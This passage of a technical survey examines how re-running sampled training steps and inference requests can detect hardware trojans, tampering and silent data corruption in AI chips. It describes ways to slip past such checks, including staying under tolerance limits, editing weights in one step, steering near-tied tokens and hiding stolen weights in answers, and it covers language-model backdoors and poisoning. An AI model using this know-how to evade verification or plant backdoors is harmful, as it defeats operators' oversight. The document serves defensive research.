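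Ge and colleagues reply that a company seeking accuracy has no reason to do this. They also ran two standard attacks that try to tell whether a given record was in the training data. With up to 60 forged steps, these attacks did no measurably better than against honest private training. That is good evidence about the forged gradients they tested, but the argument for tolerating them assumes the attacker wants accuracy. Someone who plants a trojan to expose one person's data or produce one wrong behaviour has a different motive, so the threshold of 50 shouldn't carry over to trojans.

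### Small errors that add up

A corrupted step can also go undetected when the TEE re-runs it, if the error is within the tolerance. Ge and colleagues measure the difference between the two gradients as a fraction of the clipping length. This difference is tiny on most uncorrupted steps, but on a few it is about ten times larger than usual, typically because a record's gradient is almost exactly at the clipping length and clipping magnifies a rounding difference. If the tolerance is loose enough that these rare steps don't stop uncorrupted runs, a trojan could introduce errors that large on every step without being detected.

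Their solution treats the two cases separately. For RoBERTa, the rules for a re-run step are:

- If the difference is at most 0.0016, the TEE accepts the step but adds the difference to a running ledger. It stops the run when the ledger passes a limit.
- If the difference is larger, the TEE recomputes the gradient with more precise, 64-bit numbers. It accepts a remaining difference of up to about 0.012 but counts how often this happens, and stops the run after too many cases.
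- If the difference is larger still, the TEE stops the run immediately.

The ledger covers only the tenth of the steps that the TEE re-runs. Because the selection of steps is secret, a trojan cannot be timed to cause errors only in the other steps, so the ledger limits the total error over the whole run. If the hidden errors for RoBERTa add up to more than 5.48 clipping lengths, the run has at most a 5% chance of finishing. For GPT-2, the threshold is 9.5 clipping lengths.

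A trojan that shifts every gradient by 0.0015 clipping lengths stays just below the first limit. Over a RoBERTa run of 14,210 steps, these shifts would add up to 21 clipping lengths, but the trojan would reach the total allowance of 5.48 after about 3,700 steps. In further tests, one clipping length of hidden error moved the model about as far as one fully forged step, so the tolerance lets an attacker move the model about as far as five to ten extra forged steps would.

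The limits come from honest runs on a particular GPU and main processor, and the operator has to set them again for a different GPU. If an untrusted chip has a trojan that is already active during these calibration runs, the trojan's errors will count as normal and widen the tolerance.

### Faked segments and altered blocks

Nguyen and colleagues tested re-running together with a check that needs much less computation and uses only statistics of the gradients. They trained three kinds of small network and attacked them in three ways: flipping the signs of some gradient entries, training on wrong data, and faking part of the run.

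The most useful statistic was the share of the gradient that points in a consistent direction, calculated as the square of the average entry divided by the average squared entry. Flipping a fraction f of the signs leaves the squares unchanged but multiplies the average by 1 − 2f, so the statistic falls to (1 − 2f)² of its original value. That is 64% when 10% of the signs are flipped and 16% when 30% are. The check caught every run with 30% of the signs flipped, but in two of the three kinds of network it caught none with 10% flipped. It missed all faked stretches of training, because the forger filled them with copies of genuine statistics.

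The check would also miss a rarely triggered trojan, because it averages over the run. If a trojan flips half the signs in one step out of a thousand, the average falls by only 0.1%.

Re-running ten random segments caught every run with flipped signs or wrong data, because these attacks affected every segment and re-running any one of them would expose the attack. Partly faked runs passed about as often as the formula for uniform sampling predicts, with one exception. When 10% of the image classifier's run was faked, the ten draws missed the fake part in 47% of runs, against an expected 30%. Chance alone would produce a miss rate this high just over 1% of the time, but Nguyen and colleagues tested nine combinations of network and faked share, so one such result is not very surprising.

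Tolerance was also a problem for the image classifier, because its GPU calculations were not exactly repeatable. The checker set the tolerance from a separate training run, and it varied from 5% to 84% of the distance that the weights moved in a segment. At 84%, the re-runs would reveal only a very crude payload. Even with these tolerances, the checker rejected about 3% of honest runs.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that re-running a segment does not check whether the next segment started from the weights the first one ended with. If a trojan changed the weights between two segments, both would still re-run correctly. Comparing the fingerprint of each segment's final weights with that of the next segment's starting weights reveals the change, and this takes little enough computation to do for the whole run.

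Jin and colleagues calculated how well sampling would work when fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter language model on 2,048 examples. Each block in the table covers four layers over eight steps.

| Attack | Blocks re-run | Chance of a catch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skip half of the steps | 5%, at random | 99.3% |
| Skip a quarter of the steps | 5%, at random | 87.3% |
| Replace every layer in one step | 20%, at random | 87.3% |
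| Change 20% of the parameters in one step | 30%, at random | 51.4% |
| Poison 10% of the examples | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
| Poison 10% of the examples | 10%, input blocks only | 97.8% |

Random checks are very good at catching a provider who skips work and much worse at catching brief tampering, which touches few blocks.

The run appears to have only 16 blocks that receive training examples, and the poisoned examples fit into two of them. The checker has to re-run about 13 of those 16 to reach the 97.8% in the last row, so the 10% must be a share of all blocks in the run. This plan re-runs nothing in the later layers, where a trojan could act undetected.

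### Getting different GPUs to agree

The rounding differences that make wide tolerances necessary arise partly because different types of GPU have different numbers of computing units. The software therefore splits a large multiplication differently on each type, which changes the order of the additions. Differences in memory speed can also change that order. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same model on three types of Nvidia GPU with the same software, data order and random seed. Each type could repeat its own result exactly, but the three types produced different models. An exact comparison would therefore need a second GPU of the same type, which may well carry the same trojan.

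Calculating with 64-bit numbers on both machines and rounding to 32 bits after every layer usually removes most of the differences. Small errors survive when a value lies close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down. In a simplified example with whole numbers, one GPU gets 2.4999 and rounds to 2, while the other gets 2.5001 and rounds to 3, and the two runs increasingly diverge from there.

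Srivastava and colleagues therefore have the first machine record which way it rounded, so that the second can round the same way. The first machine must record this only near a boundary, because elsewhere the record can cause errors. For example, if the first machine gets 3.0001 and the second gets 2.9999, both round to 3 on their own, but an instruction to round down would turn the second number into 2.

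With this method, all three GPUs produced identical final weights for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and for a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the repeat took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The main drawback is storage. The record for the image classifier took up 96 megabytes per step, or about 7.5 terabytes for the whole run, although the second machine needed only about 25 of the recorded decisions in each step.

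An exact match would make spot checks far more sensitive, because any error that remains after rounding would cause a mismatch. A trojan could still falsify the record of rounding decisions, but each false entry changes a number by only one unit in its last place. Srivastava and colleagues think an attacker could do little with such small changes, but they call for more research.

Their own scheme repeats the whole run instead of a sample. This catches even a single corrupted step, because the second machine starts from the original weights and never uses the first machine's incorrect ones. The two runs differ from the corrupted step onwards, and a binary search through fingerprints of the saved weights finds where the difference began. The drawback is that the scheme needs a second complete training run on trusted hardware.

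*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) accepts rounding differences and tries to describe them better. The researchers trained models on ten GPUs, measured how far honest gradients differed, and used the results to set a limit on acceptable differences. They use percentiles of the differences between individual entries because a single overall distance can hide a large change in a few places. For example, if rounding shifts every entry of a million-entry gradient by one unit, the overall distance is 1,000. If a trojan shifts one of those entries by 100 instead, the distance rises only to about 1,005, even though that entry differs 100 times as much as any other.

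With fixed training settings, the limit rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest results. When Su and colleagues reused it with other data and GPUs, it rejected 0.055% on average and 1.1% at worst. Random checks added 14.3% to the computation, and none of the attacks they tried got past them. They designed the limit to catch tampering in the intervals that the checker re-runs, so the random sample still has to include a tampered interval. In some tests, they saved storage by keeping the weights only every 2,000 steps. Longer intervals can require a looser limit, which may make it easier to miss a trojan that corrupts just one of those steps.

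### How few corrupted steps can do harm?

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds harmful examples to a model's training set. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor that made language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish in response to a certain phrase. The largest model needed about as many poisoned documents as the smallest, although it had trained on over 20 times as much text.

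If each of the 250 poisoned documents falls in a different step, re-running a random 1% of steps has a 92% chance of including at least one affected step. If ten documents share each step, only 25 steps are affected and the probability falls to 22%. Jin and colleagues also consider a backdoor from the literature that used 1,401 poisoned examples. With 16 of these examples per step, they fit into 88 steps.

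Re-running a sampled step does not reveal poisoned training data if the poison is already in the operator's records, because the trusted machine trains on the same poisoned examples and gets the same result as the GPU. To catch altered data, the checker needs a clean copy or a fingerprint made before the change. Re-running catches altered arithmetic without either, because the GPU's result is wrong for the recorded input.

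The two kinds of attack also face different limits, so 250 documents can't be converted into a number of corrupted steps for a trojan. A poisoned document makes a chip with no trojan compute a harmful gradient. To produce the same gradient by changing arithmetic, a trojan would need the right values for millions or billions of entries, far more than a small hidden circuit could store. It might instead replace part of the text as it enters the chip and let the chip compute the harmful gradient. Re-running that step from a copy of the text made outside the chip would expose the change.

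In other ways, an attacker who tampers with arithmetic has more freedom. A wrong gradient doesn't have to match any possible example, and it can be enormous if gradients aren't clipped. A trojan that can reach the weights doesn't need a gradient. Jin and colleagues tested two known methods of planting a backdoor by directly editing a language model's weights. Re-running the affected blocks clearly revealed the changes, but such an edit needs only one step, which a random check will probably miss. The trojan would need a way to identify which weights to change. Later training might also undo the edit, so the last step of a run would be a good time to make it, but the operator can always re-run that step with very little extra compute.

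Clipping forces an attacker to use more steps. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues trained image classifiers with very tight clipping while an attacker tried to plant a backdoor by adding a pattern to some of the pictures. The attacks generally worked best when more than half of the pictures in an altered step carried the pattern, and they failed when the attacker altered steps at random times. Even a successful attacker had to resume the attack after stopping, because the backdoor faded during honest training. These results suggest that a randomly firing trojan would struggle to plant a backdoor under tight clipping, though it could still damage the model in less specific ways.

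The number of corrupted steps an attacker needs therefore ranges from one, for a direct edit of unprotected weights, to hundreds, for poisoning under ordinary conditions. None of these experiments establishes a number below which corrupted steps are harmless. An operator who wants to rule out harm from a single step has to limit what one step can do, since random re-running at an affordable rate will usually miss a single corrupted step.

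### Re-running as a way to verify AI agreements

Some proposals for international agreements on AI rely on partial re-running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how one country could check that another is not secretly training a very large model. A data centre would keep a register of what its chips did. Inspectors would re-run part of the declared work to check the register, then confirm that the unexplained chip time is too little for a forbidden training run.

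Random sampling works much better for this purpose than for finding a rare trojan. A large secret training run takes up a substantial share of a data centre's time, so many entries would be false, and a few dozen re-runs would probably include one of them.

The proposals also need trusted hardware, which is both a political and a technical problem between rival states. The re-runs would have to happen in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak their models and data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests using small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure. Power meters and other sensors in the main data centre would help show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing.

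In this arrangement, the cluster checks the main data centre's results, so only the cluster's own chips have to be trustworthy. Locks and guards prevent tampering after delivery but don't protect against a trojan added at the factory. If both sides buy from the same manufacturer, the cluster may contain the same altered circuit as the chips it checks.

Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for features built into AI chips, and their research agenda includes scanning a chip's layout and comparing it with the published design. They also list as unsolved the problem of recognising code and data designed to pass a partial re-run while concealing a violation.

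## Experiments with re-running sampled inference requests

Re-running a language model's answer is in one respect harder than re-running a training step, because the software by design chooses words at random and the checker has to reproduce those choices as well as the arithmetic. Several groups worked out how to do this in 2025 and 2026. They tested their methods on wrong settings, software bugs and attempts to smuggle out data, but not on hardware trojans.

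### How to replay an answer

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and sampling software then picks a token. A common method adds a random number to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. The temperature setting scales the random numbers, and at temperature zero (greedy decoding) the software picks the token with the highest logit. The random numbers come from a seed, so a checker with the same prompt, weights, settings and seed can recreate them.

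Suppose that after "The cat sat" the totals are 9.10 for "on" and 9.08 for "beside". A small rounding difference on another machine could reverse the order. If that machine continued generating from there, the rest of its answer would differ too, because each token depends on the text before it. The checker therefore gives the trusted machine the prompt and the whole recorded answer, and the machine computes which token it would have chosen at each position, given the recorded text up to that point.

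The trusted machine can re-run all positions of an answer in parallel, which is much faster than generating the answer. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) put the speedup at three to five times in *DiFR*. If the trusted machine is as fast as the suspect one, re-running every request would add roughly 20–33% to the machine time instead of doubling it. A slower trusted machine would reduce or eliminate this advantage.

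If a trojan changes one token, the replay shows a mismatch only at that position. The later tokens match because they follow correctly from the changed one.

### Why two honest runs can disagree

A server usually processes several requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order in which a GPU adds numbers. An answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, who ran one prompt 1,000 times through a large Qwen model with greedy decoding and got 80 different answers. In a test in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a smaller Qwen model gave the same answer when a prompt was run alone and in batches of 32 and 128, but in a batch of eight the answer differed from the 58th token on.

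Most of this variation is repeatable. *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI governance* describes tests of dozens of set-ups, nearly all of which gave bit-for-bit identical results when no setting changed. Changing the batch size during generation, the attention algorithm or the way several GPUs share a multiplication changed the results, so an operator has to record all three to replay a computation exactly.

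*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, and finds that using 32-bit numbers largely removes the differences in output that appear with 16-bit numbers.

Karvonen and colleagues measured how often the recorded token matched the trusted machine's choice in honest runs. For two eight-billion-parameter models, the rate was about 99% on every set-up. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it was almost 100% when both sides used the same type of GPU and the same software, 97% when the answers came from an older GPU, and 95% when they came from different software. This model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, and a tiny difference can change which ones it uses.

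At a 99% match rate, a correctly computed answer of 500 tokens contains five mismatches on average. An operator who rejected every answer with a mismatch would reject nearly all of them, so the operator must also consider how large each mismatch is.

### What DiFR measures

Karvonen and colleagues' main score, Token-DiFR, is the margin by which the trusted machine prefers its own token to the recorded one:

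(ℓ_v + T × g_v) − (ℓ_c + T × g_c)

Here v is the trusted machine's choice, c is the recorded token, ℓ is a logit, g is the random number from the seed and T is the temperature. If the tokens match, the margin is zero. If the record has "beside" where the trusted machine prefers "on", the margin is 0.02, probably because of rounding. If the record has "moon", with a total of 4.10, the margin is 5.00. The checker caps very large margins, averages over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest runs.

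A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares activations. The serving machine uses a random projection that both sides know to compress the thousands of activations at a position into a few numbers, which it stores. The trusted machine does the same, and the checker measures the distance between the two sets of numbers. This method can detect differences even when the tokens match, and it doesn't need a shared seed. However, it can't detect errors in how the software then chooses the token.

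The experiments tested four wrong settings, using three models and 2,000 prompts. The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. Each number measures how well the score separates faulty batches of tokens from honest ones when it may flag at most 1% of the honest batches. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

| Fault | Token-DiFR, 300 tokens | Token-DiFR, 10,000 tokens | Activation-DiFR, 16 tokens |
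| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stored attention data in 8 bits instead of 16 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wrong random seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The paper's headline result for 4-bit weights, above 0.999 within 300 tokens, was calculated without a limit on false alarms. With false alarms limited to 1%, the result is 0.977. Token-DiFR did detect the wrong temperature when the trusted machine had the same GPU type and software as the serving machine.

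The rarest fault in these experiments was a sampling bug that, for 1% of tokens, ignored the logits and picked at random from the top 2 or top 32 tokens. With the top-2 version on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average margin didn't separate faulty batches from honest ones. A score that counted only the most extreme 0.01% of margins separated them perfectly with 10,000 tokens, about 100 of which were affected by the bug.

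A high score does not always mean a fault. When Karvonen and colleagues tested five public services that run Llama 3.1 8B, two of the three with the highest scores used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference.

### Systematic faults and rare ones

Karvonen and colleagues argue that a checker needn't examine every answer because "systematic issues will manifest consistently across randomly sampled outputs". This is true of a wrong model or number format, which affects every request, so a few re-runs will catch it if they contain enough tokens. The paper mentions a bug at Anthropic that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and went unnoticed for weeks. Regular spot checks would probably have found it much sooner.

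The argument fails for a trojan that fires on one request in a billion. If the operator re-runs a million of its billion daily requests, the sample includes a corrupted one about once every thousand days. Re-running the other requests doesn't help detect the trojan, however many tokens they contain, because the chip computed those answers correctly.

Averaging can hide the trojan even when the sample includes the corrupted answer. Suppose the trojan changes one token out of 500, with a margin of 5. This raises the answer's average margin by 0.01. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, honest margins have a standard deviation of 0.25 when the answers come from an older GPU than the trusted machine's. If tokens vary independently, the average over 500 tokens has a standard deviation of about 0.011 (0.25/√500) across honest answers, so the trojan's effect looks like ordinary noise.

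With matching GPUs and software, the standard deviation is 0.02, so the same change would stand out. But the cap on large margins could still hide it. The cap that worked well for detecting wrong number formats, the 99.9th percentile of honest margins, is 0.01 in the matching set-up and would cut the trojan's margin from 5 to 0.01. An operator looking for rare triggers should therefore also examine the largest uncapped margin in each answer.

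Other systems share this premise. *IMMACULATE* (2026) audits random requests and pools their logit differences, so that small deviations become visible over many requests. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) has the provider attach a cryptographic proof about a random sample of the computation behind each answer. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Song explicitly excludes detecting small tampering with output tokens from the system's goals, since the aim is to catch providers who save money by computing less.

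### Checking answers for hidden data

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider an attacker who has taken over the server running a model and wants to steal its weights. The attacker hides the weights in ordinary answers by choosing certain tokens over others. A separate verification server re-runs a random sample of the logged answers with the recorded seeds and looks for tokens that an honest run would hardly ever produce.

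Rounding still leaves the attacker some choice of tokens. If two tokens are acceptable at a position, choosing between them can carry one bit. A position with A acceptable tokens can carry at most log₂ A bits, and the sum over all positions in an answer is the most the attacker can hide in it without detection. Rinberg and colleagues calculated this limit for four models, using 500 real chat prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the limit was below 0.5% of what the attacker could otherwise send, so a theft that would have taken one day would take more than 200 days.

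The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 10⁻² (1%) for this result, but its introduction gives 10⁻² percent (0.01%). The difference matters because the rate is per token. In answers of 500 tokens, a 1% rate would produce at least one false alarm in nearly every answer, while a 0.01% rate would produce one in about 5% of them.

The result also depends on the thief needing to move a lot of data. If 1% of messages carry hidden data, 12,460 random re-runs have a 99% chance of including at least 100 of them, but a trojan may need to alter only one message. It also needs very little information. An unrestricted token can carry about 16 bits, so 0.5% of that is 0.08 bits per token, or 40 bits in a 500-token answer. That is very little for someone stealing a terabyte, but a trojan needs only one bit to change "approve" to "reject".

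Rinberg and colleagues list five assumptions:

- The verification server runs its code correctly.
- The system logs every message accurately, and an attacker can't alter the logs.
- The attacker can neither predict nor influence which messages the server re-runs.
- The verification server doesn't leak the weights itself.
- The random seeds come from a source that the attacker doesn't control.

To meet the first assumption, they suggest simple, closely monitored code, a TEE, or several independent servers. They also suggest reverting to code from before the break-in, which is sensible against hacked software, but old code on a chip with the same trojan would repeat the same error. Their suggestion to use ordinary processors, even slow ones, is more useful against a trojan in the GPU.

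### Committing before the draw

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is designed to keep attackers from predicting the sample in a network where strangers run parts of a model for each other. Each machine first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its activations. The system draws random positions only after every machine has published its fingerprint. Each machine must then reveal its activations at those positions and prove that they match its fingerprint.

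The network has no trusted machine. It relies on most participants being honest, which helps little if they all bought GPUs with the same trojan. Wang and colleagues say a check takes about 1% as much computation as the original request. For one model, they timed the check at 33 milliseconds and the answer at 1,278 milliseconds, which puts the overhead at 2.6%, still a small fraction.

They set the tolerance by comparing a Mac with an Nvidia RTX 5090. One condition for a result to pass is that fewer than 5% of its values differ in the exponent, the part of a floating-point number that sets its rough size. This easily separated a model with compressed weights from the original, because compression changed the exponent in about 17% of the values. But a payload that changed only a few values might pass.

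### A hundred false alarms a day

If the operator re-runs a million requests a day and wrongly flags one uncorrupted answer in 10,000, it will get 100 false alarms a day. The next table shows how many real alarms a trojan would add if every re-run of a corrupted answer exposed the trojan.

| Trigger rate | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
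| 1 in a thousand | 1,000 | 100 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.001 | 100 | 0.001% |

For a small trigger rate q and false-alarm rate f, the share of alarms that are real is about sq/(sq + f), where s is the sensitivity. At a trigger rate of one in a billion, the operator would spend about a thousand days investigating 100,000 false alarms for every real one. By then the staff would probably have stopped taking the alarms seriously.

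Counting alarms would not reveal a trojan that fires on one request in a million, because it would add one alarm a day while the number of false alarms would vary by about 10 a day by chance. Even over a year, the trojan would add 365 alarms to an expected 36,500 false ones, a number that would itself vary by about 190 by chance.

One in 10,000 may also be optimistic. In Karvonen and colleagues' data for Qwen3-30B-A3B with matching GPUs and software, one honest token in 100,000 had a margin above 2.4. Flagging every answer with a token above that level would cause about 5,000 false alarms in a million answers of 500 tokens. The trusted machine had ruled out another one in 10,000 honest tokens before sampling, because the settings allow only the most likely tokens. Flagging those as well would add about 50,000 false alarms. Most of these tokens were probably close to the cut-off. Rinberg and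 colleagues found a similar problem and reduced it by also checking the rank of the token's raw logit. If it was among the top eight, for example, they treated the token as suspicious rather than dangerous.

Raising the threshold also reduces false alarms, but lowers sensitivity. Re-running more requests doesn't increase the share of alarms that are real. An operator who re-ran all billion daily requests would catch the one-in-a-billion trojan about once a day, among 100,000 false alarms.

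### Replaying a mismatch again

A second replay is cheap because it involves only the flagged answers. Three more re-runs for each of 100 alarms add 300 to the million that the operator already does. It is best to make them on different machines:

- Another trusted machine shows whether the first one made a mistake. If the second agrees with the suspect chip within the tolerance, the original alarm was probably noise or a fault in the first machine.
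- The suspect chip shows whether the error returns. The operator has to restore the original batch and settings, since a different batch size can change an honest result. To see exactly what happened, the chip should also write the answer token by token as before.
- A trusted machine using 32-bit numbers gives a more accurate reference. If the suspect chip's logits are much further from this reference than rounding normally puts them, rounding is an unlikely explanation.

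A repeatable mismatch can come from a defect, a trojan or a harmless difference in rounding. Two types of GPU can consistently round differently from each other, so the mismatch recurs whenever the operator repeats the test. Comparing the results with the 32-bit reference helps the operator distinguish these causes. Testing a second chip of the same type as the suspect, from a different production batch, also helps, although that chip may contain the same trojan.

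The operator should also keep a record of errors that don't return, since a trojan triggered by a count may have caused them.

VeriLLM also has a second round. If the checkers reject an answer, the machine that produced it can request a recheck by a larger group. This protects honest machines from false alarms, but VeriLLM does not recheck answers that wrongly passed.

### Errors within the tolerance

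A second replay happens only if the first finds something unusual. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that rounding leaves the choice of token open at about 2% of positions, or ten in a 500-token answer. A trojan could activate only when two tokens, say "safe" and "unsafe", are almost tied at an important point, and then push the choice towards the one its designer wants. The margin would be as small as in an honest run. More sampling would not help, because the sensitivity to this payload is close to zero. However, the trojan's circuit would have to recognise the right moment, which seems difficult for a small circuit.

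The size of this gap depends on how similar the machines are. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, 1% of honest tokens from the older GPU had margins above 0.61, so an operator who wants few false alarms has to accept changes of that size. With matching GPUs and software, only 0.1% of honest tokens had margins above 0.01. However, a matching GPU may have the same trojan.

Activation-DiFR would narrow the gap for a trojan that changes the activations. If the trojan changes only the final choice of token, the activations are still correct and the operator has to rely on the token margins.

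Liu and Tsai found a similar limit for compressed model files. Their statistics could distinguish random tampering from legitimate rounding only when the tampering affected more than about 0.2% of the weights, and this threshold rose as they allowed for more kinds of computer. The statistics did not detect a targeted change to the part of the model that represents input tokens.

Exact replay would remove the need for a tolerance. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that controls the hardware and software so tightly that every honest re-run gives the same bits, and the checker only has to test whether two outputs are equal. Making inference exactly repeatable can slow it down. According to a forum summary of Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 seconds with software that gives the same result at any batch size.

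*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) avoids this slowdown by recording the conditions of the original run and reproducing its rounding errors exactly. The replay can run on a different type of GPU, because software can imitate the order in which the original GPU adds numbers. Cankaya showed this for several Nvidia GPUs. If it also worked on another manufacturer's chips, an operator could compare results exactly without trusting the original manufacturer's hardware.

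## Rare hardware errors observed in machines in service

Engineers have measured many deployed chips that corrupt arithmetic by accident. They call this silent data corruption, meaning that the hardware returns a wrong result and raises no error signal. Some of these faults closely resemble a dormant trojan. They appear only with particular data, the chip passes its factory tests, and the program continues with the wrong number. Because nobody has measured a trojan corrupting arithmetic in deployed chips, these accidental faults are the best available evidence on how well tests and re-runs find rare wrong results in real workloads.

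### The Pentium division bug

In October 1994 Thomas Nicely, a professor at Lynchburg College, publicised a division error in Intel's Pentium processor that he had found while studying prime numbers. Pratt (1995), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, explains the cause. The chip does long division in base 4 and looks up each digit of the answer in a table. Five entries in the table were 0 when they should have been 2. Very few divisions reach those entries, so with random numbers only about one pair in nine billion gives a wrong answer.

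Sharangpani and Barton's *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor* (1994) gave Intel's estimate of the risk, and IBM Research (1994) responded with a very different estimate.

| | Intel | IBM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that a division is wrong | 1 in 9 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| Divisions per user per day | 1,000 | 4.2 million |
| Average time between errors | 27,000 years | 24 days |

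(Nine billion divisions at 1,000 a day would take about 25,000 years, so Intel's published figure is slightly off.)

Intel assumed that every pattern of bits was equally likely. IBM pointed out that the bug needs a divisor with a long run of 1s in its binary form, which random numbers hardly ever have but ordinary decimal arithmetic often produces. Dividing by 3 is safe, for example, but dividing by the result of 4.1 − 1.1 is not, because the computer's answer is slightly below 3. When IBM added and subtracted ten random amounts such as $4.57, one result in 300 was a risky divisor. For typical work, IBM assumed that one divisor in 1,000 was risky and estimated that one numerator in 100,000 gives an error with such a divisor, which makes one division in 100 million wrong.

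This makes errors 90 times as likely per division as Intel thought. The rest of the gap, a factor of 4,200, comes from the number of divisions. IBM assumed about 4,700 a second during 15 minutes of heavy calculation a day. So the dispute over bit patterns takes up most of IBM's paper but explains much less of the gap than the dispute over how much people use their computers.

Neither company measured what users did, and the true rate varied enormously between users. When Pratt divided small whole numbers after subtracting a millionth from each, he got a noticeable error about once in 400 divisions, more than 20 million times the rate for random numbers. A trojan's trigger rate measured on random test inputs may therefore be wrong by many orders of magnitude for real traffic, even when no attacker is choosing the inputs.

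Random tests could still have found the bug. By Pratt's figures, it causes one error per 75 minutes of non-stop random division, so about four hours of testing would have given a 95% chance of seeing one. Hand-written tests were likely to miss it, because nobody writes tests for table entries they believe the chip can never reach.

At IBM's error rate for the Pentium division bug, a user who re-ran 1% of divisions would have caught an error about every 2,400 days. But the bug was in the design, so users could have pooled their checks. IBM calculated that 100,000 users would meet about 4,000 errors a day. Re-running 1% of their divisions would have caught about 40 of those. The re-runs would have needed a different kind of processor, since a second Pentium with the same table would have given the same wrong answer.

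### A processor core that failed on one calculation

In *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues at Meta describe a fault in one core of one processor. Engineers found the fault because a decompression program was leaving some files out of its output. The program calculated each file's size first and skipped those whose size it wrongly calculated as zero. The engineers reduced the job to a single thread, traced the wrong sizes to one core, and then narrowed the fault down to a single operation. The core calculated the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156, but correctly returned 142 for 1.1 to the power of 52.

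A circuit designed to recognise a cheat code would behave in much the same way. A tester who tried 52 would have passed the core. The engineers were also lucky that the error produced a size of zero, which makes a file disappear. A slightly wrong size might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Once they had the right input, they could easily confirm the fault because the core made the same mistake every time.

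### How often AI clusters meet such faults

Large training runs use so many chips that rare faults occur routinely. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 to silent data corruption, and Google estimated that such corruption occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini.

The most informative count comes from ByteDance. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days at that rate, which fits Google's estimate. Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure, such as an invalid loss value. Meta's figure is equivalent to one per 3.5 million GPU-hours, but it includes only events that interrupted the run, so the true number of corruptions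 was probably higher.

ByteDance's detection system, AEGIS, uses two main methods:

- Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and calculates them again later. AEGIS takes a fingerprint of the result each time, and on a healthy GPU the two match exactly. This found 12 of the incidents.
- AEGIS checks a random sample of matrix multiplications in much the same way as Asvadishirehjini and colleagues, but with plain row sums instead of a random vector, and re-runs the suspicious ones. These checksums, together with warnings about unusually large checksum differences, found the other six.

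The sampling rate kept the slowdown to 0.86%, but sampling could miss faulty GPUs, so 18 is a minimum. Other tests found one more, whose error was in a part of the model that AEGIS did not cover. There were few false alarms. Of 21 warnings about unusual checksums, 11 came from GPUs with reproducible faults and six from a single GPU that remained suspicious although standard tools found nothing wrong. Three came from different GPUs early in training, when the numbers are less predictable.

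ByteDance found 13 of the 18 incidents in the first half of the period and five in the second, as it removed the bad GPUs. Removing them works because an accidental fault is confined to one chip. If a trojan is in the chip's design, a replacement of the same model would have it too.

### Training on machines with natural faults

In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 GPUs that had developed faults in ByteDance's clusters. One miscalculated a matrix multiplication only when the inputs were within certain ranges, and its errors were smaller than 0.001. Temperature readings, clock speeds and error counters looked the same as on healthy GPUs. Even when replaying the workload that had raised the alarm, the company's faulty GPUs gave wrong results at rates ranging from 100% of replays down to one in 100 million.

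Tests before deployment caught only a quarter of the faults. Another 40% appeared around a year into service, apparently because heavy use slowly changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. Standard diagnostic tools missed more than 60% of the faulty GPUs. Lei and colleagues got a similar result on eight faulty machines, where the vendor's tests caught two and AEGIS caught all eight. This comparison favours AEGIS because ByteDance had already used stress tests to keep visibly bad GPUs out of the cluster.

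Zheng and colleagues' own method, SDCHunter, reruns the real training work. When a training run misbehaves, SDCHunter splits the cluster into two halves, gives both the same data, and compares fingerprints of the results. It then repeats the suspicious part on healthy machines until it finds the first wrong number. They report a 100% detection rate for real faults, but these appear to be the 40 faults that SDCHunter had already found. The rate was 91% for faults they injected themselves. SDCHunter starts only after somebody notices a problem, so it does not look for corruption that goes unnoticed.

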